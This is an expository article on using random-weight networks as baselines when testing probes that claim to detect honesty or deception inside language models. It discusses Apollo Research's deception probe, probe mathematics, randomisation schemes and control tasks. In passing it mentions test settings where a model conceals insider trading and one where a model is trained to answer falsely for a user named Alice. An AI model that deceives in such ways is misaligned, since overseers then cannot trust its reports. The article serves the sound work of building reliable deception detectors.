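# Untrained network baselines for claims that language models internally represent deception or honesty

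## What a probe for honesty measures, and what an untrained network is

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to make each prediction. Researchers who want to know whether a model is lying often examine these activations instead of relying on the model's words. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to sort activations into honest and dishonest. When the probe sorts new examples well, they report that the model internally represents honesty, truth or deception. An untrained baseline helps check whether the probe's score supports that claim. The researcher repeats the whole procedure on a network of the same design whose weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts, are random. This network has learned nothing, so the probe's score on it comes from the text, the network's design and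 the probe itself.

Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes a probe for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained the probe on simple examples and tested it in more realistic settings, including one where the model conceals insider trading. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999 at telling honest responses from deceptive ones. That score alone doesn't show how much of the separation depends on what Llama learned. One way to find out is to run the same transcripts through an untrained network, which has the same structure as Llama but is filled with random numbers, and train the same probe on it. A score of 0.55 would mean that nearly all of the separation depends on what Llama learned, while a score of 0.9 would mean that most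 of it is available without any learning.

### From text to activations

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network replaces each token with a fixed vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in current models. This token embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two operations in each. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in "New Orleans is in" the vector for "Orleans" takes something from "New". A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. In the usual design both operations add to the vector instead of replacing it:

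h after the layer = h before the layer + attention's contribution + the small network's contribution

The running total for a token is called its residual stream, and most probes use the value of this stream at a given layer as their activation vector. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an instruction at the start of a conversation can affect the activations of every token after it.

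An untrained network has the same layers and attention as a trained one, and it turns a sentence into activations of the same size. Its predictions are useless, but different sentences still generally produce different activations. Some researchers randomise every weight, while others keep the trained token embeddings and randomise the rest, which makes for a different comparison.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without correction for the number of tests, found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The salmon served as a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism being studied. A network with random weights can serve as a null model for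 a probe. In a small demonstration in the paper, a simple probe on BERT, an older language model, classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews with nontrivial accuracy even though all of BERT's weights had been randomised.

### The probe and its score

A linear probe turns an activation vector h into a single number:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant that shifts the total. A positive score might stand for "deceptive" and a negative one for "honest". Training the probe means choosing w and b while the language model stays fixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses logistic regression, the most common method. Each training transcript has a label y of +1 or −1, and training minimises the average of the penalty log(1 + e^(−y × score)). This penalty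 is large when the score has the wrong sign and approaches zero as the score moves further to the correct side.

When h has more entries than there are training examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. This holds for both random and trained networks, so a training score is almost no evidence about either. Researchers therefore test probes on examples held out of training. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trains each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and tests it on the remaining 20% or on a different dataset. The second test is harder because a probe can learn a quirk of one dataset that happens to correlate with the label.

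Apollo's figures are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive responses the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest responses 0.6 and −1.0. The deceptive response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score negative examples higher. Because only the order matters, AUROC needs no cut-off between "honest" and "deceptive". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) prefers it for this reason, since no single cut-off suits probes whose scores lie on different scales. AUROC is convenient for the same reason when one of the two networks being compared is random.

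There is also a way to get w without any fitting. The difference-in-means probe takes the average activation of the positive examples, μ⁺, and the average of the negative ones, μ⁻, and sets

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark favour the difference in means because logistic regression can classify well and still find the wrong direction. If another feature of the text lies along a direction that overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts w to avoid the interference, so w no longer lines up with the truth direction. For test data from the same source as the training data, they multiply the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix (a table of how the entries of h vary together). With unlimited data and two normally distributed classes that have the same covariance, this gives the same direction as logistic regression.

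### Truth, belief and deception

A probe learns whatever its labels track, and the labels in this field track several different things under similar names.

Truth is a property of a statement. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false no matter who says it or why. Marks and Tegmark study only truth in this sense and explicitly exclude deception and obedience to instructions. In one of their examples, a user asks for an incorrect answer about which country Paris is in, and the model answers that Paris is in Egypt. The answer is false, but it follows the user's instruction.

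*Representation Engineering* (2023), a study of reading and controlling concepts inside language models, calls a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods and honest if it asserts what it believes is true. A model that is mistaken about a fact can therefore be honest and untruthful in the same sentence. Researchers disagree about whether a network has beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein would call an internal representation belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent and uniform, and that the model uses it to produce its output.

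Experimenters need something easier to check, so they usually infer belief from what the model says in other circumstances. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ask the model each question five times as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They treat the answer it gives consistently as its default belief, and a response that contradicts this belief as a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a narrower rule. A reply counts as a lie only when the prompt tells the model to deceive and the model then gives a wrong answer about a statement it normally judges correctly. These rules are workable, but they assume that the new prompt changed what the model says without changing what it believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, sets a stricter standard by asking for test models that verifiably believe the opposite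 of what they say.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes mistakes, hallucinations, and statements that a model knows to be false but makes without intending to deceive. The paper discusses a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, which probably executes a learned response without aiming to make Alice believe anything. Role-play is harder to classify. When von Klinski and colleagues tell a model that it is a staunch conspiracy theorist, it answers that the government faked the Moon landing. The answer is false and contradicts what the same model says as an assistant, but it is unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or just playing the part.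 Smith and colleagues regard that ambiguity as a serious obstacle to labelling examples at all.

### How researchers make the training examples

The standard dataset for truth probes is a list of short factual statements. Marks and Tegmark use the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with cities of more than 500,000 inhabitants in widely recognised countries, leaving out city-states and cities that share a name. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a false one, as in "The city of Baghdad is in China." They draw the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements. Otherwise, a country with many large cities, such as China, would appear mostly in true statements, and a probe could score well by detecting the country's name.

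Probes for honesty and deception more often use pairs that have the same statement but different instructions. *Representation Engineering* places a true statement after the request "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and again after a version with "a dishonest person". The direction extracted from such pairs classifies held-out pairs with over 90% accuracy. Apollo Research took its simple training data from this design. Bajwa and Poesio use a close variant with 306 true facts. In one pair, they tell the model that it is either an honest or a deceptive AI assistant, the user asks for a fact, and the reply is "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They cut the last five words from every fact so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe receives activations only from the reply (7 of the 56 tokens in this example), because the prompt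 contains the label.

The label for each text in such a pair indicates which instruction came first. Neither text contains a lie, but researchers hope the difference in activations reflects an intention to finish the sentence dishonestly. Von Klinski and colleagues note that the prompt alone predicts the label in several published training sets, and that in some it is the only difference between the honest and dishonest examples. Other sets avoid this by pairing a truthful and a dishonest response to the same prompt, so the label depends on the wording of the response instead.

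These choices strongly affect what an untrained network might score. In the city statements, the label depends on whether the city and country match. Random weights encode no geography, so there is little reason to expect a probe to do well on cities it has not seen. In the instruction pairs, the label is a word in the prompt. The reply's token embeddings are identical in both halves of a pair, but attention carries traces of earlier tokens into later ones, and random attention also does this to some extent. A probe on a random network could therefore separate the "honest" and "deceptive" halves by detecting traces of that word.

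### Three claims that a good score may support

If a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out examples, then at minimum the label can be decoded, meaning that some weighted sum of the activations separates the two classes. The test score establishes this for data like the test data. A high score on an untrained network doesn't contradict it, but shows only that the label can be decoded from that network's activations too.

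A stronger claim is that training created the structure that makes the label decodable. This is plausible for truth, which can be useful for a model to learn. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so telling them apart helps predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line. This is one way training can produce such structure, but the structure behind any particular probe's score may have arisen differently.

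If a probe scores 0.98 on the trained network and 0.90 on an untrained one, with the same examples, layers and procedure, only the 0.08 difference is evidence of something learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a distinct failure mode to measure whether a concept is decodable and then report that the network computes it.

The most ambitious claim is that the model uses the structure when it produces its output, and testing this requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along the directions their probes found, to see whether the model would label false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it does true ones. With probes trained on the city statements and interventions on Spanish–English translations, the logistic regression direction scored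 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction 0.77, although the two probes classified the translation statements about equally well. Evidently, a probe can classify well using a direction that has little effect on the model's answers.

An untrained baseline cannot show whether a trained model uses the information a probe detects. A random network's activations carry traces of which words are in the prompt, and a trained model relies on those words, so a high untrained score does not show that the trained model ignores the information. A large increase over the untrained score does not show that the model uses it either, because training can leave a pattern in the activations that has no effect on what the model writes.

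## What a network with random weights keeps from its input

An untrained network's activations retain much of the text it is given. Simple algebra shows what a linear probe could find in those activations, without an experiment. What the probe can find depends mainly on whether the words alone are enough to predict the label and on which activations it reads.

### Averaged embeddings are word counts

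The simplest case is a probe on the token embeddings, before any layer has acted. To build an untrained network, researchers draw one random vector for each token in the vocabulary and use it wherever the token occurs. Let e_t be the vector for token t, and let c_t be the number of times t occurs in a text of n tokens. Many probes read the average activation over a text, which at this stage is

average = (1/n) × Σ c_t e_t

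with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. A linear probe with weights w and constant b turns this into

score = (1/n) × Σ c_t (w·e_t) + b

Each occurrence of t therefore adds the same fixed amount, w·e_t, and word order has no effect. This makes the probe a bag-of-words classifier for any w. Dividing by n removes text length from this formula, although untrained transformers leak length in other ways.

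The probe can also reproduce any bag-of-words classifier if the dataset has few enough distinct tokens. If word weights u_t separate honest texts from deceptive ones, the probe reproduces that classifier when w·e_t = u_t for every token in the dataset. This gives one linear equation per distinct token and one unknown per activation dimension. The equations have a solution for every choice of u_t if the embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Random vectors are linearly independent with probability 1 as long as the distinct tokens do not outnumber the dimensions.

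For example, suppose "is" has the vector (3, 1) and "not" has the vector (1, 2), and the probe should ignore "is" and add 1 for every "not". The weights w = (−0.2, 0.6) do this, because they give −0.6 + 0.6 = 0 for "is" and −0.2 + 1.2 = 1 for "not". The probe can tell the words apart even though their vectors are arbitrary.

The activations of LLaMA-2-13B have 5,120 entries, and a few thousand short statements built from a template can easily contain fewer distinct tokens than that. A large collection of chat transcripts probably contains more, in which case the probe can't reproduce every set of word weights exactly, but it may lose little. *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* (Arora, Khodak and colleagues, 2018) studied this case using compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a small number of measurements.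 Word counts are such a list because any one text uses a tiny part of the vocabulary. The paper showed that combining word vectors preserves essentially all the information in the counts of words and short phrases. According to *Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (2019), it follows that when the word vectors are made of random +1s and −1s, a linear classifier trained on the combined vectors does about as well as one trained on the original counts. One reason is that random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 5,120 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.014 in size, so the words interfere with each other very little.

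### What reaches the last token

Other probes read the activation of a single token, often the last one. At the embedding layer, that vector contains no information about the rest of the text. Attention in the first layer adds information from other tokens.

For each token, attention computes a relevance score for that token and every earlier one, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. In an untrained network the scores are all close to zero, which makes the weights nearly equal. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses this to derive how much of each token reaches the last one. The token at position i takes in about 1/i of every token up to and including itself. Leaving out normalisation and the small neural network in each layer, one layer becomes

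h after the layer = (I + aM) × h before the layer

Here h is the stacked vectors of all the tokens, I is the identity matrix, and M is a matrix whose row i has 1/i in its first i places and zeros after that. The number a sets how strongly attention contributes. Each of the network's H layers applies (I + aM) once.

With three tokens, two layers and a = 1, the last token's final vector is the sum of 1.28 times the first embedding, 0.94 times the second and 1.78 times its own, or shares of 32%, 24% and 44%. The last token's own share is the largest because each layer adds to its vector instead of replacing it. The first token has a larger share than the second because it is also part of the second token's average, which gives it more routes to the last token's vector.

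In longer texts and deeper networks, the middle of the text has much less effect on the last token's final activation. Chowdhury gave Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, random weights, ran it on texts of 2,048 tokens, and measured how strongly that activation responds to a change at each position. The strongest response was about 100 times the weakest, and the curve over positions closely followed the formula. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use to mark word order, made practically no difference before training. Untrained GPT-2 networks gave a curve of the same shape.

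In this simplified model, the last token's activation is still a weighted sum of token embeddings, so a probe on it adds up one contribution per word. Each word's contribution now also depends on its position.

The small neural networks that the formula leaves out make earlier words harder to read. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) passed sequences of random vectors through an untrained 12-layer transformer and compared the last-token activations of different sequences. Cosine similarity should be near 0 for unrelated vectors and is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. It averaged 0.46 in the full transformer, 0.0001 with attention alone and 0.25 with the small networks alone. The small networks contain a function that passes positive numbers and suppresses negative ones, so its output has a positive average for any input. This pushes all activations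 in a common direction. Attention then averages over tokens, which preserves that shared direction but cancels much of what distinguishes the tokens.

A component that is the same for every text can't help a probe, but it does little harm, since the constant b can absorb it. The harm comes from the small size of the remaining differences, because a probe needs large weights to read them and most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation.

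*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give the same last-token activation in a randomly initialised transformer. The distance between the two activations is a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw hits with probability 0. At least one setting of the weights separates the two prompts, so the second case holds. In principle, then, the last activation identifies the whole prompt, but the theorem doesn't imply that a weighted sum of its values can extract any particular fact about that prompt. To recover text in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues use the activations at every position and try candidate tokens one by one until the network reproduces those activations, which is far more than a linear probe does.

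### Labels that words give away and labels that they don't

Pairing Paris and Tokyo with France and Japan gives four statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". Two are true (Paris with France, Tokyo with Japan) and two are false (Paris with Japan, Tokyo with France). A bag-of-words classifier gives Paris, Tokyo, France and Japan the weights p, t, f and j. The other words add the same amount to all four scores, so they don't affect how the scores compare.

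| Statement | Label | Score | Score if p = f = 1 and t = j = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | true | p + f | 2 |
| Tokyo, Japan | true | t + j | 0 |
| Paris, Japan | false | p + j | 1 |
| Tokyo, France | false | t + f | 1 |

The two true scores add up to p + f + t + j, and so do the two false ones. If both true statements scored above some cut-off and both false ones scored below it, the true total would be larger than the false total, so no choice of weights can classify all four statements correctly. It is possible to classify three correctly, as the last column shows with a cut-off of 1.5.

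AUROC is a stricter measure than accuracy here. If f and j differ and p and t differ, a true statement outscores a false one in two of the four possible comparisons. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every choice of weights. The difference-in-means probe has no direction, because each word occurs equally often in the two classes and the average true embedding therefore equals the average false one.

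The argument applies to any score that adds up one contribution per word. It still holds when the contributions depend on position, provided that all four statements have the same layout, so it covers the simplified last-token model too. It also holds for trained token embeddings. "Paris" and "France" may have similar vectors after training, but a weighted sum of the two still can't show whether they match. That requires combining the city with the country, which happens in the layers.

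On a real dataset, a bag-of-words probe can do worse than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's dataset has one true and one false statement per city. If a random split puts the true statement about Baghdad in the training set and the false one in the test set, the probe learns to associate "Baghdad" with truth, which raises its score for the false statement. The reverse happens for other cities, and both errors tend to push the test AUROC below 0.5. Keeping both statements about a city in the same set avoids this.

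Pairs that differ only in their instructions ("an honest person" or "a dishonest person") work very differently. Suppose that a single token, at position k, differs. In practice "an" also becomes "a", which only makes the two texts easier to tell apart. In the simplified model, the last activations of the two texts differ by

(weight of position k) × (e_dishonest − e_honest)

The words that the two texts share cancel when one text's activation is subtracted from the other's. The length of the statement changes the size of this difference but not its direction, so a probe that learns the direction from some statements can use it on new ones. How well the probe ranks texts about different facts depends on how large the difference is relative to the rest of the activation. A probe that reads only the reply can test this account. It should score exactly 0.5 on the token embeddings, because those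 are the same in both texts, and can score higher only after the first attention step.

### Why a perfect training score means nothing

A probe can easily reach a perfect training score when it has more weights than training texts. For example, a probe trained on 2,400 texts with activations of 5,120 entries reproduces every label exactly if its weight vector w satisfies w·h = y for each text, where h is the text's activation vector and y is its label, +1 or −1. This gives 2,400 equations with 5,120 unknowns. If the activation vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists whatever the labels are.

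Cover's theorem, which Thomas Cover published in 1965, gives the general count. For N points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear probe can separate is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1. The points must be in general position, which means no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. When N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, which is every possible labelling. Some labellings become impossible only beyond that, and when N reaches 2(d + 1) a linear probe can separate exactly half of them. In 5,120 dimensions this takes 10,242 points.

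The theorem does not apply to the four city statements, even though they are only four points in thousands of dimensions, because the points are not in general position. The averaged embeddings of the true statements have the same sum as those of the false ones, so the four points are the corners of a parallelogram and lie in one plane. The later layers of an untrained network are nonlinear and bend this parallelogram out of its plane, and a probe can then usually fit all four labels. The probe has only memorised four sentences, so the fit should not carry over to new cities.

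### Ways to randomise a network

Researchers randomise networks in several ways, and a score on one kind of random network may not match the score on another.

| Scheme | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at step 0 | The architecture and the model's own random starting weights | Everything training changed, including the size of the weights |
| Matched Gaussian weights | The mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The arrangement of the weights and any extreme values |
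| Shuffled weights | The exact set of values in each matrix | Their arrangement |
| Trained embeddings kept | What training stored in the token embeddings | What the layers learned |
| One block reset | All layers except one | What that layer learned |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared several kinds of random network on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers also released the weights from before the first training step (step 0). On several of their measures, networks with matched Gaussian weights resembled the trained model more than the step-0 network did. They suspect this is because training can greatly change the size of the weights, and matching preserves the trained size. Size probably matters for probes too. Larger weights give the layers more influence relative to the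 token embedding. They also move attention's relevance scores away from zero, so the nearly equal weighting that Chowdhury assumes may no longer hold.

Keeping the trained embeddings makes a larger difference in principle. With random embeddings, a probe learns nothing about words missing from its training data, because their vectors are unrelated to all the others. Trained embeddings place related words near each other, so a probe that has learned a weight for "lie" can apply a similar one to "deceive". A probe's improvement over a fully random network therefore includes whatever training put into the embeddings, while its improvement over a network with trained embeddings and random layers shows mostly what the trained layers add. A study that claims a model computes honesty in its middle layers needs the second comparison.

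Resetting one block is a narrower test, and its result is harder to interpret. The residual stream carries information around the reset block, so a probe's score may drop only slightly even if that block normally contributes a lot. Later blocks also receive inputs unlike those in training, which can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that keeps the trained layers but gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs. This breaks the assumption behind the bag-of-words derivation, because "not" no longer has a fixed vector and the average no longer carries information about which words the text contained. They expected chance-level results. The control can expose a fault in the procedure, but it is too weak to replace an untrained network, which keeps information about the words in its input.

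*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several of these schemes and notes that each tests something different. It also recommends two null models that need less compute. One shuffles the labels, which shows whether a procedure finds patterns in noise but not whether a real pattern came from training or from the text. The other randomly rotates the activations at the layer under study, but this can't work for the usual linear probe.

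### Why a rotation leaves the score unchanged

A rotation R turns every activation h into Rh and preserves all lengths and angles. An L2-regularised probe minimises

average logistic regression penalty + λ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For any probe w on the original activations, consider the probe Rw on the rotated ones. Since rotations preserve products, (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, so the two probes give every text the same score. The second term is also the same, because Rw is as long as w. The best probe on the rotated activations is therefore the rotated version of the best original probe, and it has the same AUROC on the training data and on any test data.

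For example, a quarter turn takes the activation (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and the probe (2, −1) to (1, 2). The score is 6 − 1 = 5 before the turn and −1 + 6 = 5 after it.

A study that used this rotation as its baseline would find an increment of zero no matter how much the network had learned. The same is true with a difference-in-means probe, because the difference between the two averages rotates with them. Reusing the old probe instead of training a new one doesn't help, because the old w then points in an arbitrary direction and fails on any network.

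Rotation can, however, change the score if the researcher first rescales each entry to the same variance, or uses a penalty that favours probes with few nonzero weights, because the individual entries then matter. Rotation is therefore a reasonable null model for a claim about single neurons. It cannot test a claim that a direction in the activations represents honesty, because the rotated activations still contain that direction in rotated form.

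### Tasks that random transformers can perform

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) found that an untrained network can do more than keep a blurred copy of its input when that input is suited to the network. They froze the layers of small transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the token and position embeddings and the output layer, which turns the final activation into a prediction. All the networks had two layers, and the main ones had activations of 1,024 entries.

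The four tasks were to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199, to find the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, to add two ten-digit numbers, and to check whether a string of parentheses balances. The table shows median test accuracy over ten runs.

| Task | Random layers, embeddings and output layer trained | Random layers, only output layer trained | Everything trained |
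|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

With trained embeddings, random layers solved all four tasks. On ten-digit addition, they beat a fully trained LSTM, an older kind of network, which reached 53% accuracy. Zhong and Andreas attribute this to what they call subspace selection, in which the trained embeddings confine the activations to a few directions where the random layers happen to compute something close to the required function. Wide networks have many such directions, but when activations had only 16 entries, accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%.

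Training only the output layer is the closest case to a probe, since that layer is a linear readout of a frozen random network. It failed on three of the four tasks. On modular addition, it got 47.9% of the training examples right but only 0.4% of the test examples, and random guessing would get 0.5%. On the parentheses task, it matched the fully trained network, although the task seems fairly easy, since even a network with 16-entry activations and trained embeddings reached 87.3%. Whether parentheses balance depends on their order as well as their counts, so a probe on an untrained network may sometimes pick up more than a bag-of-words classifier could.

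These results show that a random network isn't empty, but they have limited bearing on the untrained baseline, because a probing study doesn't tune the embeddings to suit the random layers. Heap and colleagues point out that even in their partly randomised network, the embeddings were trained with the original layers and never adapted to the random ones.

Random layers are also poor at storing facts. Zhong and Andreas trained networks with 128-entry activations to memorise arbitrary values for pairs of numbers. The fully trained network recalled 80.5% of the values, while the network with random layers recalled 4.5% and stored about a seventh as much information per trainable parameter. The link between a city and its country is an arbitrary association of this kind.

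## Probes for grammar, sentiment and place on untrained networks

By 2018, researchers were running probes on untrained sentence encoders, which turn sentences into vectors, to learn which grammatical facts those vectors contain. Encoders with random weights did better than most people expected. Later researchers responded with new ways to judge a probe and, eventually, a formal statistical test.

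### Random sentence encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, built ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences taken from books. Their best encoder was an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions. The untrained version was only partly random because it kept its trained word vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of the tasks, alongside that of a probe that reads only the average of the word vectors.

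| What the probe predicts | Majority class | Average of word vectors | Random LSTM | LSTM trained to translate into German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| Order of the main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 |
| Whether a noun or verb is replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
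| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 |

Tense is easy to probe because English sentences often mark it more than once. In 95.2% of test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can succeed by adding up tense cues from individual words. The trained word vectors probably help a lot, since no main verb form appears in both the training and test sets.

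The random LSTM's score on the replaced-word task is harder to explain. The network reached 73.3%, even though adding up word vectors barely beats guessing and word position shouldn't help, because the replaced word can be anywhere. Conneau and colleagues could only suggest that something in the architecture was responsible. Six of the seven training tasks gave almost the same score, between 73.2% and 73.6%, and the seventh lowered it to 62.1%. Without the random network, a reader could reasonably have concluded that learning to translate teaches an encoder which words fit a sentence.

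Training can also remove information. Probes were much better at identifying which words a sentence contained from the random LSTM than from the translation encoder. The baseline depends on the architecture too. An untrained convolutional network scored only 47.5% on the order of the main phrases and 81.7% after the same translation training, a gain more than three times the LSTM's.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomised the word vectors as well. Their probe, a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units, labelled words in newspaper text with one of 45 parts of speech or one of 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the first layer of the encoders for different amounts of probe training data.

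| Task and network | All data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, untrained | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Parts of speech, language model | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Parts of speech, each word's most common tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Supertags, untrained | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Supertags, language model | 93.0 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Supertags, each word's most common tag | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

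For parts of speech, the increment grows from 2.9 to 20.3 points as the probe's training data shrinks, even though the networks and the task stay the same. An increment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many examples the probe was trained on.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a few positions away. Probes on untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network, so the trained networks' advantage on grammar cannot come from a better record of the surrounding words.

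Probes for honesty are usually trained on small datasets, such as Bajwa and Poesio's 306 facts, but a small dataset doesn't guarantee a low untrained baseline. With instruction pairs, a probe only has to detect the effect of one word, and a few hundred examples may be enough for that.

Probes for parts of speech scored 93.8% on the first layer of the untrained networks and about 90.5% on the second. They also scored higher on the first layer of most of the trained encoders. The architecture alone produced the peak in the untrained networks, though researchers sometimes take the layer where a probe peaks as the place where a model computes something.

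### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and replaced the labels. In their control task for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise one for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

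They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model made of LSTMs. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the larger one could have scored almost as well by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training to discourage overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity.

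Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer beat its second on accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang think word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

A control task measures what the probe can learn by itself, while an untrained baseline measures what the architecture and the text supply. Hewitt and Liang present the two as complementary, but their results can conflict. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. Its accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the study. Low selectivity suggests that the probe learns much of the task itself, but the comparison with random networks suggested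 the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels isolate the probe's own ability, since the network's activations may also make those labels easier or harder to learn.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control task. The task gives each word a single fixed tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words, which is unlike any real grammatical task.

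Control tasks are also a poor fit for some probes used in safety research, such as the difference-in-means probes in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026). These probes have no hidden layer to shrink, and they are built from one set of contrasting examples and scored on another without further training. The study instead compares them with probes built from randomised labels and with random directions. It divides by the spread of each control's scores because the two controls differ more in spread than in average.

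### Description length

A probe's accuracy shows how well it predicts the labels but not how hard that accuracy was to achieve. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

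In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. With K possible labels, each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block. If the probe gives the correct next label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero for a confident and correct probe. After each block they retrain on everything sent so far. The total is

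length = (labels in the first block) × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p

with the sum running over all later labels.

Suppose eight labels, each "honest" or "deceptive", are split into blocks of two, two and four. On a trained network, the probe gives the correct labels a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, so the total is 2 + 0.64 + 0.30 = 2.94 bits. On an untrained network, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, so the total is 2 + 2 + 1.29 = 5.29 bits. Both probes get every label in the last block right, so their accuracy on that block is the same, but the total for the untrained network is almost twice as large.

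Voita and Titov applied this method to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before the model adds any context. Code lengths are in kilobits, and a code that ignored the activations would be about 5,100 kilobits long.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
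| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
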